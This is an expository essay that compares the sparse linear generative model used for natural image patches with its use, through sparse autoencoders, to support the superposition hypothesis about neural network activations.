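# Sparse causes of natural images and the superposition hypothesis for neural network activations

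## One equation applied to two kinds of data

A sparse linear generative model describes each data item as a weighted sum of patterns from a shared set, with most of the weights at or near zero. In the 1990s, vision scientists applied the model to small square patches of photographs. They assumed that a scene has few active causes at a time, where a cause is something in the scene that produces part of the image, such as a surface, a boundary or a light source. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs, now apply the same model to the numbers inside a network. They rely on the superposition hypothesis that trained networks use overlapping directions to represent more features than their layers have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that researchers claim a network represents, such as a text being in French.

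*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the interpretability field, traces the current method back through work on learning better dictionaries to the sparse coding of natural images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the two share a mathematical template, with internal activations replacing images or audio signals. But using the same equation does not make the evidence transferable, and a good reason to believe the model of photographs may be no reason to believe it of a network. This leaves open whether the superposition hypothesis has as much support as the older assumption that natural images have sparse causes.

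### The equation and its vocabulary

The model is

x = Ds + noise

Here x is one data vector, a list of m numbers. D is the dictionary, a table with m rows and n columns. Each column, called an atom, is the pattern that one coefficient adds to the data. The vector s holds the n coefficients, which give the strength of each atom in x. The noise is the part of x that the atoms don't account for. D stays the same for the whole data set, while s changes from one x to the next. Lewicki and Sejnowski used this form, with Gaussian noise, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wrote the same sum for images and called it a "linear superposition". They meant only that the patterns add up, which is a much weaker claim than the superposition hypothesis for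 networks.

The model is generative because its equation describes how to produce data by choosing coefficients, adding up the atoms in those amounts, and adding noise. Researchers observe only the x's, so they have to estimate both D and every s by fitting the model to them.

A small example shows why that is hard. Suppose the data has m = 2 dimensions and the dictionary has n = 3 atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). This dictionary is overcomplete because it has more atoms than the data has dimensions. The data vector x = (3, 4) can be produced exactly by the coefficients s = (3, 4, 0), (0, 0, 5), (1.5, 2, 2.5) and infinitely many others. Lewicki and Sejnowski explain that the choice among them depends on an assumption about how the coefficients are distributed. With no noise, a Gaussian assumption selects the solution with the smallest sum of squares, here (1.5, 2, 2.5), which uses all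 three atoms. A Laplacian assumption (a distribution with a sharp peak at zero) selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, here (0, 0, 5), which uses one. Both solutions fit the data equally well, so the sparseness of the second comes from the assumption.

In the strict sense, a set of coefficients is sparse if most of them are exactly zero, for example if only 64 of 3,072 are nonzero. Work on images often uses a looser sense. Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki, in *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture*, describe a sparse distribution as one "peaked at zero with heavy tails". Such a distribution has more values near zero, more extreme values and fewer in between than a Gaussian of the same variance. For the Laplacian, about 13% of values fall within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, against 8% for the Gaussian, and about 1.4% fall more than three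 standard deviations away, against 0.27%.

Kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, measures this. It equals 3 for a Gaussian. If a coefficient is zero nine times in ten and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance, its variance and fourth central moment are both 0.1, so its kurtosis is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. If it is nonzero only one time in a hundred, its kurtosis is 100. A Laplacian variable has a kurtosis of 6 but is almost never exactly zero, so high kurtosis does not by itself show that a coefficient is often exactly zero.

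Some authors subtract 3 from the kurtosis, which puts the Gaussian at zero. Olshausen and colleagues evidently do, since they treat "positive kurtosis" as a mark of sparseness. Olshausen and Field report that kurtosis rose from 7.0 with random atoms to 20 with learned ones, but they do not say whether they subtract 3. They explain that kurtosis is above the Gaussian value even with random atoms because the fit pushes weak coefficients towards zero whatever the atoms are.

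### A patch of an image and a layer of a network

A natural image patch is a small square cut from a photograph of an ordinary, usually outdoor, scene. Olshausen and Field cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. They filtered the photographs first, because squared error gives most weight to broad areas of light and dark. The filter evened out that weighting and also removed the finest detail. Listing a patch's 256 filtered pixel values in a fixed order gives a vector with m = 256. An atom also has 256 numbers, so it can be viewed as an image.

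Olshausen and Field's dictionary had 192 atoms for an input of 256 pixels, so the best-known sparse code for images was not overcomplete relative to the number of pixels. They instead compare the number of atoms with the "meaningful dimensions" of the input. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, defines overcompleteness relative to the "effective dimensionality of the input space", which filtering makes smaller than the number of pixels.

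An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer of a neural network for one input. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of processing blocks. Each block adds its result to that vector, and the running total is the residual stream. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), for example, each x is the residual-stream vector of a single token after a given block, so a sentence of twenty tokens yields twenty data vectors at every layer. These vectors can't be viewed as pictures, so researchers have to find out what an atom stands for by looking at which inputs give it a large coefficient.

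The two kinds of data are pixel values and network activations, so a study of images can use either. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts from image patches, but its x is the list of 768 numbers that a vision network computes for each patch, and it fits 8,192 atoms to these lists.

| Role | Image patches | Network activations |
|---|---|---|
| Data vector x | Filtered brightness of the pixels in a small square (256 numbers for 16 by 16) | The numbers at one layer for one input, such as a token or a patch (768 in the aircraft study) |
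| Atoms | Small patterns of light and dark | Directions in the layer's space, each a candidate for the direction of a feature |
| Coefficients s | Strength of each pattern in this patch | Strength of each candidate feature in this input |
| What does the mixing | Optics and the layout of the scene | Weights that the network learned in training |
| Who holds the coefficients | Model neurons in visual cortex, one for each coefficient | Latents of a model fitted afterwards; no single unit of the network need hold them |

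The settings differ most in the last two rows. Physics mixes a scene into an image regardless of whether the mixing can be undone. Training sets a network's weights, and later layers have to work with the result, so training may favour mixtures that are easy to read.

Olshausen and Field offered their coefficients as a model of simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges and bars of a particular orientation at a particular place. An experimenter can record from these cells and compare the recordings with the coefficients. In the network case, the researcher already has a complete recording, x, but not the coefficients. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain from latent variables in the world to data to the network's representation of the data. The image model covers the first link, from latent variables to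 data, while a sparse model of activations has to hold across both links.

### What a sparse autoencoder is

Researchers usually fit the model to activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a single-hidden-layer network trained to reproduce its input. The hidden layer is wide and mostly inactive, whereas traditional autoencoders use a narrow one for compression. The hidden units, called latents, correspond to s. The encoder computes their values from x, and the decoder multiplies those values by D to reconstruct x.

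Training adjusts the SAE's weights over many recorded activations to reduce the squared difference between each activation and its reconstruction. It also keeps most latents at zero, either by penalizing the sum of their absolute values or by keeping only a fixed number of the largest.

Olshausen and Field found the coefficients of each patch by a separate minimisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this does not scale to modern language models, so an SAE predicts the coefficients in one step. The predicted coefficients may not be the best available code. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives four latents per activation dimension, with 64 active at a time, as typical for language models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A layer of 768 dimensions would then have 3,072 latents, about 2% of them active. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which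 introduces a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, recommends a width of 262,000 latents for most users, with about 30 to 60 active, or roughly one in five thousand.

Terminology in this literature is loose. *Position* (2025), which argues for SAEs as tools of discovery, states that it uses "feature, activation, neuron, and dimension interchangeably". Three terms are worth keeping separate: a latent is a unit of the SAE, an atom is the corresponding decoder column, and a feature belongs to the network under study. Showing that a given latent corresponds to a feature requires evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore refers only to "candidate" feature directions.

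### Six premises

"Sparse causes" and "superposition" each bundle together several claims that can fail separately. Five of the six below apply to both settings.

1. The components exist apart from the fit. A fitting procedure returns a dictionary for any data whatever, so the dictionary alone is no proof. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) states the assumption plainly: a sparse combination of latent variables produced the data. Klindt and colleagues concede that positing such a process is "somewhat controversial", and that more people accept the weaker view that one can extract features from data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) drops the assumption and asks what the best dictionary looks like for data that no sparse process generated.

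2. The components are sparse. Only a few of the many possible causes should be at work in one patch, and only a few features in one token. How few is open. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) concerns latents that are active on more than a tenth of inputs, and defends them, as its title announces, as real features. If that is right, sparsity holds for many features and not for all.

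3. The components add linearly. Doubling a coefficient doubles its contribution, and one component's contribution does not depend on which others are present. Images put this under strain straight away, since a nearer object hides what is behind it. Klindt and colleagues tried whole pictures. They fed a vision network an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together, and the activations for the first two summed to roughly the activation for the third. Over ten such examples the sum beat their baseline in the network (p < 0.00001) and failed to in the pixels (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples is not many, and a test on whole objects does not settle whether edges add within a 16-by-16 patch.

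4. The components outnumber the dimensions. Researchers choose the width of an SAE themselves, so a dictionary with n far above m does not show that a network has that many features. If it does have them, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, and interference follows, meaning the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features with overlapping directions. In the small example above, suppose that the true code for (3, 4) is (0, 0, 5). Someone who reads the first atom's strength by projecting x onto (1, 0) gets 3, although its coefficient is zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, therefore adopt a definition with two parts: the directions overlap, and some decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated tolerance.

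5. A fit can identify the components. Identifiability is the property that the data determine the true atoms, up to order and scale. Where the experimenter built the data, one can check. Lewicki and Sejnowski mixed three sources, and then four, into two channels; their algorithm recovered every direction correctly and the magnitudes less precisely. Olshausen and Field likewise recovered the patterns from which they had composed artificial images. Photographs and trained networks come with no answer key. And *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that several sparse codes can represent the same x equally well even when the dictionary is fixed, with matters more complicated still when the fit has to learn the dictionary too.

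6. The network uses the components. This one applies to networks only. A property may be easy to read from an activation while every later layer ignores it. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction: a feature that people can describe well in words need not be one that the network uses, and to show use one has to change the feature and measure what happens to the behaviour. An image does not use its causes. The nearest equivalent is whether the visual cortex makes use of a sparse code, which is a claim about brains, and the statistics of photographs could be exactly as the image model has them even if it were false.

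## What the image model says about the causes of images

The sparse model of images grew out of a hypothesis about nerve impulses. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) asked about the function of sensory relays, the junctions where one set of nerve fibres passes its signals to the next. The answer he discussed at greatest length was that relays recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy is the fraction of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. Barlow assumed that a relay can vary only how often its output fibres fire, so reducing redundancy means using as few impulses as possible on average. To do this, the relay assigns outputs with few impulses to common messages and outputs with many to rare ones.

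Barlow's smallest example has two fibres, A and B, running into a relay and two, X and Y, running out. Both inputs are usually silent, so the code represents that state with silence in both outputs. Suppose B almost never fires without A. B firing alone is then the rarest input, so it gets the output with the most impulses, X and Y together. Every reversible code that meets these two conditions has one output fibre that fires exactly when A and B differ. A code that saves impulses can therefore have outputs that represent relations among the inputs, and for this reason Barlow predicted that sensory neurons would respond to rather complex features. He also speculated, "for entertainment only", that at the highest level a very few neurons, perhaps only one, might represent everything we sense at a given instant. In *Single Units and Sensation*, he made a version of this idea into a dogma, that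 the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with the fewest active neurons.

None of this says that scenes have few causes. Saving impulses pays off whenever some messages are more common than others, whatever produced them. The claim about images came from David Field. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, credit his papers of 1987 and 1994 with the argument that each feature detector should be active as rarely as possible, and they explain it with an identity for any two outputs u₁ and u₂:

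H(u₁, u₂) = H(u₁) + H(u₂) − I(u₁, u₂)

H is entropy, the average information in a quantity, and I is mutual information, the amount of information one output gives about the other. If a recoding keeps the joint entropy on the left fixed, lowering the two separate entropies must also lower the mutual information. A distribution peaked at zero has low entropy for its variance, so making the outputs sparse is one way to make them less redundant. Whether photographs have a sparse code is an empirical question. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, used measurements of 55 calibrated scenes to suggest that they do. He proposed that a natural scene is, to a first approximation, a "sum of self-similar local functions", small patterns that have the same form at different sizes and places.

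### Why correlations between pixels are not enough

Principal component analysis, the standard alternative at the time, uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels to find perpendicular patterns that capture as much of the variance as possible. When Olshausen and Field applied it to 8 by 8 patches, the 64 patterns spread over the whole patch and almost none resembled the preferred patterns of simple cells. They got identical-looking patterns from noise that had the same amplitude at each spatial frequency as natural images but scrambled phases. This noise has no edges, so edges can't explain the form of the components of real photographs.

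Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, used an image of squiggly lines to show that the statistics of pixel pairs do not capture lines. Describing even a short piece of line takes at least three points at once. They recorded the joint distribution of every pair of pixels within an eight-pixel radius and synthesized a new image to match, but the lines did not reappear. When they instead matched the joint distribution of whole 3 by 3 blocks, which cover a much smaller area but include nine pixels at once, the new image had local oriented structure.

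### From the likelihood to the learning rule

Olshausen and Field originally wrote their method as a function to minimize, in which one term penalizes losing information and another penalizes spreading activity over many coefficients. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, built on an observation by Harpur and Prager to show how the same function follows from a probability model of where images come from. The derivation starts from x = Ds + noise.

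Suppose that D and s are known and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ at each pixel. The probability of observing the patch x is then

P(x | D, s) ∝ exp(−|x − Ds|² / 2σ²)

where |x − Ds|² is the squared error summed over pixels. This is the likelihood. Next comes the prior, the distribution of the coefficients before anyone has seen the patch:

P(s) ∝ exp(−β[S(s₁) + S(s₂) + … + S(sₙ)])

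S is a penalty that grows as a coefficient moves away from zero, and β sets its strength. The exponential of a sum is a product with one factor for each coefficient, so the prior treats the coefficients as statistically independent. The choice of S also makes each coefficient sparse. S(s) = |s| gives a Laplacian distribution, and S(s) = log(1 + s²) with β = 1 gives a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails than the Laplacian. Olshausen and Field tried these two and a third, and got qualitatively similar atoms.

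Multiplying likelihood and prior gives the joint probability of x and s. Taking the negative logarithm, scaling by 2σ² and dropping constants leaves the energy:

E = |x − Ds|² + λ[S(s₁) + S(s₂) + … + S(sₙ)], with λ = 2σ²β

The most probable explanation of a patch is the one with the lowest energy. When λ is larger, because the data are noisier or the belief in sparseness is stronger, that explanation uses less activity and reconstructs the patch less accurately.

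Inference means finding the s that minimizes E while D stays fixed. In gradient descent, each coefficient is pushed up by the match between its atom and the patch, pushed down by other active coefficients to the extent that their atoms overlap with its own, and pulled towards zero by the penalty. Because the atoms compete, the best coefficients depend non-linearly on the image, even though the image depends linearly on them. Olshausen and Field suggested in 1997 that this might explain the weak non-linearities that physiologists had observed in simple cells.

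Ideally, learning would choose the D that makes the observed patches as probable as possible. Computing that probability requires an integral over all the coefficients s that could have produced each patch, which is intractable. Olshausen's approximation replaces the integral with the integrand's highest value, which is reasonable when the noise is small. The learning rule is then to infer s for a batch of patches and change D in proportion to the average of (x − Ds)sᵀ. This moves each atom towards what the reconstruction missed, and moves it further on patches where its own coefficient was large.

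Maximizing the probability of the patches is the same as making the model's distribution of images as close as possible to the real one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The fit therefore gives the best description possible with sparse, independent coefficients, even if the causes of the photographs were neither sparse nor independent. Olshausen gives natural images as an example of data for which a statistically independent linear code may not be achievable, and he suggests building dependencies among the coefficients into the prior.

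### One vector and three atoms

In a two-dimensional example, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, each of length 1. The vector (1, 1) is the third atom with coefficient √2, a total coefficient size of 1.41. It is also the sum of the first two atoms with coefficient 1 each, a total of 2. Both reconstructions are exact, so they have the same likelihood. Under a Laplacian prior with β = 1, the one-atom code is e^(2 − 1.41), or about 1.8, times as probable as the two-atom code. The Cauchy penalty is also lower for the one-atom code, at log 3 = 1.10 compared with 2 log 2 = 1.39.

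With S(s) = |s| and λ = 0.2, the energy trades error against sparseness. The best one-atom code shrinks the coefficient from 1.41 to 1.31, which puts the reconstruction 0.1 away from the data. The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.263, for an energy of 0.273. The best code that uses only the first two atoms has coefficients of 0.9 each and an energy of 0.38.

The error left by the one-atom code is (0.07, 0.07), which points along the third atom, so the learning rule lengthens that atom. A longer atom can make the same contribution with a smaller coefficient, which incurs a smaller penalty, so without a constraint the atom would keep growing. Olshausen and Field prevent this by rescaling the atoms during training, a step that Olshausen admits is "rather ad hoc". If the data instead clustered around (1, 0.95), the third atom would still be the only active one, but the error would be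 (0.096, 0.046), and the atom would grow and gradually turn towards the first axis.

Even if two separate things had produced (1, 1), each adding 1 along its own axis, the model would still infer one cause. Favoring one cause is right on average only if the coefficients in the world follow the model's prior.

### What training on photographs produced

Olshausen and Field used the photographs, patches and 192 atoms described earlier. They started the atoms at random values, used the penalty log(1 + s²), and updated the atoms after every 100 patches. The dictionary settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. The average reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance, and the entropy of the coefficients fell from 4.6 bits with random atoms to 4.0 bits.

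Nearly all the atoms were localized, meaning that each is close to zero outside a small part of the patch, except those for broad, gradual changes in brightness. The atoms were also oriented, with light and dark stripes running in one direction, and bandpass, meaning that each covers a limited range of stripe widths. This range averaged 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. The atoms were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the ratio for simple cells is about 2. Olshausen and Field call these values reasonably similar, though the atoms are noticeably shorter for their width.

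The features the algorithm learns depend on the images it is trained on. It learned single pixels from artificial images made of isolated bright pixels, and gratings that fill the whole patch from images made of a few gratings. The localized stripes therefore come from the photographs in combination with the requirement that the code be sparse, and they are evidence about what a sparse code for photographs looks like. Whether the photographs were sparse to begin with depends on the statistics of the coefficients, which have rival explanations.

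It is hard to interpret the number of atoms, n, as a count of anything in the photographs, such as kinds of cause. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, fitted 12 by 12 patches with as many atoms as pixels and then with twice as many. The atoms in the larger dictionary had much the same striped form but sampled position, orientation and scale more finely. An edge can lie at any position and any angle, and a bigger dictionary covers the possibilities with smaller gaps.

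### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis is the special case with as many atoms as dimensions and no noise. If the m atoms are linearly independent, D has an inverse, and exactly one set of coefficients reproduces each patch: s = D⁻¹x. Without noise every other s has zero likelihood, so the troublesome integral collapses to

P(x | D) = P(D⁻¹x) × |det D⁻¹|

where the determinant corrects for the way D stretches volumes. Inference becomes a single matrix multiplication, and learning no longer needs the approximation. The price is that there is nothing left to choose. With only the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (1, 1) has the code (1, 1) whatever the prior says, and the prior can influence only which atoms the fit learns.

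Bell and Sejnowski had derived their algorithm differently, by training a network to maximize the joint entropy of its outputs after passing each one through an S-shaped function. Olshausen showed that their learning rule is the maximum-likelihood rule for this special case if the S-shaped function is the cumulative distribution of the prior.

Bell and Sejnowski used 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four scenes of trees, leaves and similar things. They obtained 144 filters, the rows of D⁻¹, which give the coefficients when applied to a patch. Most of the filters were localized and oriented. The corresponding atoms, the columns of D, looked like edges running across the patch and were not localized. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen's filtered photographs, however, they got localized atoms at several scales, much like his, so part of the difference between the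 two results comes from how the images were prepared.

The coefficients were also sparse, although the algorithm is designed to make them independent. Their average excess kurtosis was 10.04, compared with 3.74 for principal components and 4.5 for filters that only even out the spatial frequencies. Some of this sparseness comes from the S-shaped function, which amounts to assuming a heavy-tailed prior. Bell and Sejnowski say that an algorithm without that assumption would find a few components with lower kurtosis than a Gaussian. They also compared the joint distribution of pairs of coefficients with the distribution expected if they were independent. Independent component analysis came closest of the three methods, but this doesn't show that the coefficients are independent. They warn that for some data no independent solution exists.

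### Three readings of "cause"

In this literature, a cause may be a statistical component of the data, an edge or line in the image, or an object or surface in the world. A patch can have few causes in one of these senses and many in another. Where a dark branch crosses a bright sky, the scene has two surfaces and the image has two edges, one along each side of the branch. The model might need one bar-shaped atom, or several placed end to end if the atoms are short. A lawn is one surface, but it produces dozens of small edges and probably requires many atoms. A smoothly shaded wall has a surface and a light source but no edges, and a couple of atoms for gradual changes in brightness may be enough.

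Most of the technical papers commit only to the statistical reading. Olshausen's probability model describes images that "could have arisen from a random process" with independent amplitudes, and by "independent causes" he means terms in that process. Lewicki and Olshausen write of "sparse, statistically independent representational elements". In their 1996 *Nature* paper, Olshausen and Field conjecture that a "small number of descriptors out of a large set" can represent any given image, but a short description of an image need not match how the image came about. Bell and Sejnowski write of recovering the "underlying causes" of an image. They also write that the last step in specifying an algorithm is to "decide what constitutes a 'cause'", and they choose statistical independence, which makes a cause part of their model.

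The same papers relate their results to edges. Olshausen and Field say their atoms should not be surprising, since "natural images contain localized, oriented structures". Bell and Sejnowski's conference paper on independent components has a bolder title, *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, which identifies the components with edges. The title of the journal version calls them "edge filters". The difference matters because a filter that responds to edges can also respond to a patch that has no edge in it. Bell and Sejnowski treat edges as only a first level of structure, one that linear filters can detect, with the effects of moving, turning, resizing and relighting whole objects still to be dealt with.

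The idea that the causes of images are things in the world is older than the image model and still appears in teaching. Barlow thought that an economical code would build up an "internal model of the environment causing the past sensory inputs", although his model consists only of records of how often each combination of inputs has occurred. Braun's lecture slides *Sparse coding* (2021) go furthest, describing sparse coding as a way to learn a causal model of complex signals, through which the cortex better represents the "physical origins of sensory signals". Neither of the 1996 papers by Olshausen and Field makes that claim, nor do Bell and Sejnowski. It would need a further argument that the statistical components correspond to surfaces and lights.

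Olshausen's own placing of the model suggests that he would not expect them to. His slides for a talk, Olshausen's *Things we think we know, and things we should know*, name several image models, each with the kind of picture it accounts for. They can be put in order of how much of a photograph each one captures:

- A model of pixel histograms gets the spread of brightness values right, and its typical image is white noise.
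- A model of the power spectrum adds the correlations between pairs of pixels. Its typical image is 1/f noise, which is cloudy and has no outlines.
- "Sparse, linear causes" come next, with the label "edges".
- A model with three dimensions and occlusion has the label "surfaces", and is the closest of the four to natural scenes.

The sparse model ranks above correlations and below surfaces in this ordering, so Olshausen claims only that it captures edges. Modeling surfaces would require a different equation as well as different atoms, because x = Ds would add the brightness of a hidden surface to that of the surface in front of it.

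*The Maximal Causes of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* also models image patches with a sparse prior and independent hidden variables, but it combines the atoms by taking their maximum at each pixel instead of their sum. This is closer to how one object hides another, although the largest value need not come from the nearest object. Both rules produce edge-like atoms, so finding them is not evidence that the causes of an image add.

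## Whether heavy-tailed image statistics show sparse causes

A more direct argument for sparse causes than the look of the atoms starts from how filters respond to photographs. A filter multiplies the pixels of a patch by a fixed set of weights and adds up the results, which gives one number per patch. The argument has three steps:

1. The outputs of filters on natural images are heavy-tailed.
2. Therefore the coefficients in x = Ds are sparse.
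3. Therefore images have sparse causes.

Light reflects off objects and lands on an image plane in a way that depends on viewpoint, lighting and occlusion. Loxley (2013), in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, suggests that a sparse code may be "a step closer to inverting the process of image formation". The measurements behind the argument are solid, but its first weak point is the inference from heavy-tailed outputs to sparse coefficients.

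### The measurements

Filter outputs on natural scenes have heavy-tailed distributions, a result that has held up since Field began measuring them in 1987. Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, write that wavelet coefficients, the outputs of small filters at several sizes and orientations, typically have "much heavier tails than a Gaussian". The outputs of the filters Bell and Sejnowski found with independent component analysis (ICA) had an average kurtosis of about 13, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

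Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, instead measured the tails by fitting a curve of the form exp(−|y/λ|^p) to each filter's outputs on 7 by 7 patches from scenes around Bristol. An exponent p of 2 gives a Gaussian, 1 gives a Laplacian, and smaller values give heavier tails. On gray patches the ICA filters had an average exponent of 0.84, which corresponds to a kurtosis of about 7.8. This kurtosis is lower than Bell and Sejnowski's, probably in part because a few extreme values can dominate a kurtosis computed directly from the data.

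Eichhorn and colleagues also tried random whitening, which decorrelates the filter outputs, gives them equal variance, and chooses the filter directions at random. The average exponent was 1.01, so the outputs were almost exactly Laplacian. Their kurtosis was about 5.9, and they had about three fifths of the excess kurtosis of the optimized filters' outputs. Heavy tails therefore don't show that a filter has found a cause, since random filters produce them too.

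### Heavy tails from changing contrast

Variation in contrast across a photograph can produce heavy-tailed filter outputs without sparse causes. Pixels barely differ within a patch of sky but differ a lot within a patch of sunlit leaves. A filter whose weights sum to zero ignores the overall brightness of a patch and responds only to differences within it, so its outputs are small in the sky and large in the leaves. Pooling the outputs over the whole picture gives many values near zero and a few very large ones, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. The weights can have any pattern as long as they sum to zero.

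A filter selected for high kurtosis therefore isn't necessarily interesting. It can be just the difference between two neighboring pixels, which is also a very noisy measurement. Martín-Clemente and Hornillo-Mellado, in *Contributions to ICA of Natural Images*, analyzed a popular ICA algorithm set to maximize kurtosis and showed that its filters are built from the principal components with the least variance. These filters are all high-pass, meaning that they respond to fine detail, and their outputs are sparse for that reason.

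Wainwright and Simoncelli make the contrast explanation exact with a model called the Gaussian scale mixture. A vector of filter outputs y is

y = √z × u

where u is a Gaussian vector and z is a hidden positive number, drawn afresh for each location, that sets the local variance. For a fixed z, each output is Gaussian. Averaging over z, with u scaled to unit variance, gives a variance equal to the mean of z and a fourth moment equal to three times the mean of z². The kurtosis is then

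kurtosis = 3 × (1 + variance of z / (mean of z)²)

This exceeds 3 whenever z varies at all.

Suppose that z is 9 in a tenth of places and 1 everywhere else. The variance of an output is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, and its fourth moment is 3 × (0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1) = 27, so its kurtosis is 27 / 1.8² = 8.33. A sparse source that is zero 64% of the time and otherwise Gaussian with variance 5 has the same variance, 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, and the same kurtosis, 3 / 0.36 = 8.33.

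The variance and kurtosis of one filter's outputs don't show whether the image has a source that is usually off or a contrast that is occasionally high. In this example the full histogram would help, because the sparse source has a spike at exactly zero, but often it wouldn't. A Gaussian with exponentially distributed variance is exactly Laplacian, and the Laplacian is also a standard prior for a sparse coefficient. So when a single filter's outputs are Laplacian, as those of the random filters nearly are, both explanations fit perfectly.

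The two accounts predict different kurtosis when the outputs of two filters are combined. If both outputs share the same z and have independent Gaussian parts, the combination (y₁ + y₂)/√2, which is the output of a third filter at 45 degrees between the first two, is also a Gaussian multiplied by √z. Its kurtosis is therefore still 8.33, as it is in every other direction. If y₁ and y₂ are instead two independent sparse sources, the excess over 3 is 5.33 for each source and half that for their combination, so the kurtosis at 45 degrees falls to 5.67. Combining sixteen such sources in equal parts would give 3.33, which is close to Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, combining more independent sources brings the kurtosis closer to 3, but combining outputs that share the same z leaves it at 8.33.

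Because the two outputs share z, each also gives information about the size of the other. When y₁ is 0, the place almost certainly has low contrast, and the variance of y₂ is about 1.3. When y₁ is 4, the place has a 98% probability of high contrast, and the variance of y₂ is about 8.8. The average of y₂ is zero in both cases, so the outputs are uncorrelated even though they depend on each other. If they came from two independent sources, the variance of y₂ would be 1.8 whatever the value of y₁.

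### What neighboring filters do together

In *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control*, Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001) looked for this dependence in photographs. They used two filters of the same spatial frequency, one tilted 45 degrees from the other and shifted by four pixels, and recorded both outputs at every position. One filter's output averaged zero whatever the other's was, but its spread grew as the other's moved away from zero in either direction. When plotted, the conditional histograms form a bow tie.

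The pattern persists even when the filters are orthogonal, don't overlap, or come from a set optimized for statistical independence. White noise passed through the same filters doesn't produce it, so it comes from the images. Its strength depends on which filters are paired.

This was already known in 2001. *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization* (Lyu and Simoncelli, 2009) traces the observation to papers by Zetzsche and co-workers from 1990 and 1993. Wainwright and Simoncelli likewise report that a wavelet coefficient tends to vary more widely where neighboring coefficients are large in magnitude.

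If z makes the tails heavy, dividing each output by an estimate of √z should make it Gaussian. In the example, dividing by 3 in high-contrast places and by 1 elsewhere leaves a Gaussian. Wainwright and Simoncelli derived an estimator for the hidden variables and found that normalizing this way brings wavelet coefficients close to Gaussian. Iyer and Burge (2019) got a similar result for model neurons with oriented filters, after dividing by a factor computed separately for each stimulus and preferred feature. I would put less weight on normalization than on the bow tie when the divisor includes the output it divides, because such a divisor compresses extreme values whatever produced them.

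A single scale z for the whole image is too simple. In *Reducing statistical dependencies in natural signals using radial Gaussianization*, Lyu and Simoncelli (2009) examined pairs of outputs at increasing distances, first in natural sounds and then in images. For close pairs, the contours of equal probability were roughly ellipses, as expected if the two outputs share a scale. For distant pairs, the joint distribution looked like the product of two heavy-tailed distributions, as expected if the outputs come from independent sources.

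They then applied a nonlinear transformation designed for the elliptical case, which keeps the direction of the whitened output vector and changes its length so that the result is Gaussian. In the sounds, it removed nearly all the dependence between outputs less than half a millisecond apart. Beyond 2.5 milliseconds, it made the outputs more dependent, because the elliptical assumption no longer held. The images showed qualitatively the same pattern with distance in pixels. So nearby filters share contrast, and far-apart filters in a photograph are close to independent.

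### What oriented filters gain

Another test is how much better the sparse, independent model describes photographs than a model without edge-like features. The usual measure of dependence is the multi-information, which extends mutual information from two outputs to any number. It is the sum of the entropies of the separate outputs minus their joint entropy. It is zero only if all the outputs are independent, and ICA is a search for the linear transformation that minimizes it.

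*Factorial coding of natural images* (Bethge, 2006) compared ICA with principal components, predictive coding and several other codes that deal only with correlations between pairs of pixels. The extra gain from ICA was always less than 2%. The paper also covers a randomly drawn whitening and the Haar wavelet, with patches of 2 by 2 pixels and larger.

Others had reported far larger gains. Lewicki and Olshausen had found that learned codes improved on traditional ones by 15 to 20%, and one group had claimed more than 100% for color images. To resolve the discrepancy, Eichhorn and colleagues used the color images behind the largest claim. On gray patches, random whitening removed about 3.1 bits of multi-information per dimension relative to the raw pixels, and ICA removed a further 0.08 bits, or 2.4% of the total reduction. For color patches, ICA's share was 3.2%. These shares hardly changed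 with larger patches. They could not determine where the 100% figure had come from. Lewicki and Olshausen's images had already been filtered to remove much of the pairwise correlation, so any code had less to gain by removing the rest, and the advantage of learned codes was larger in percentage terms.

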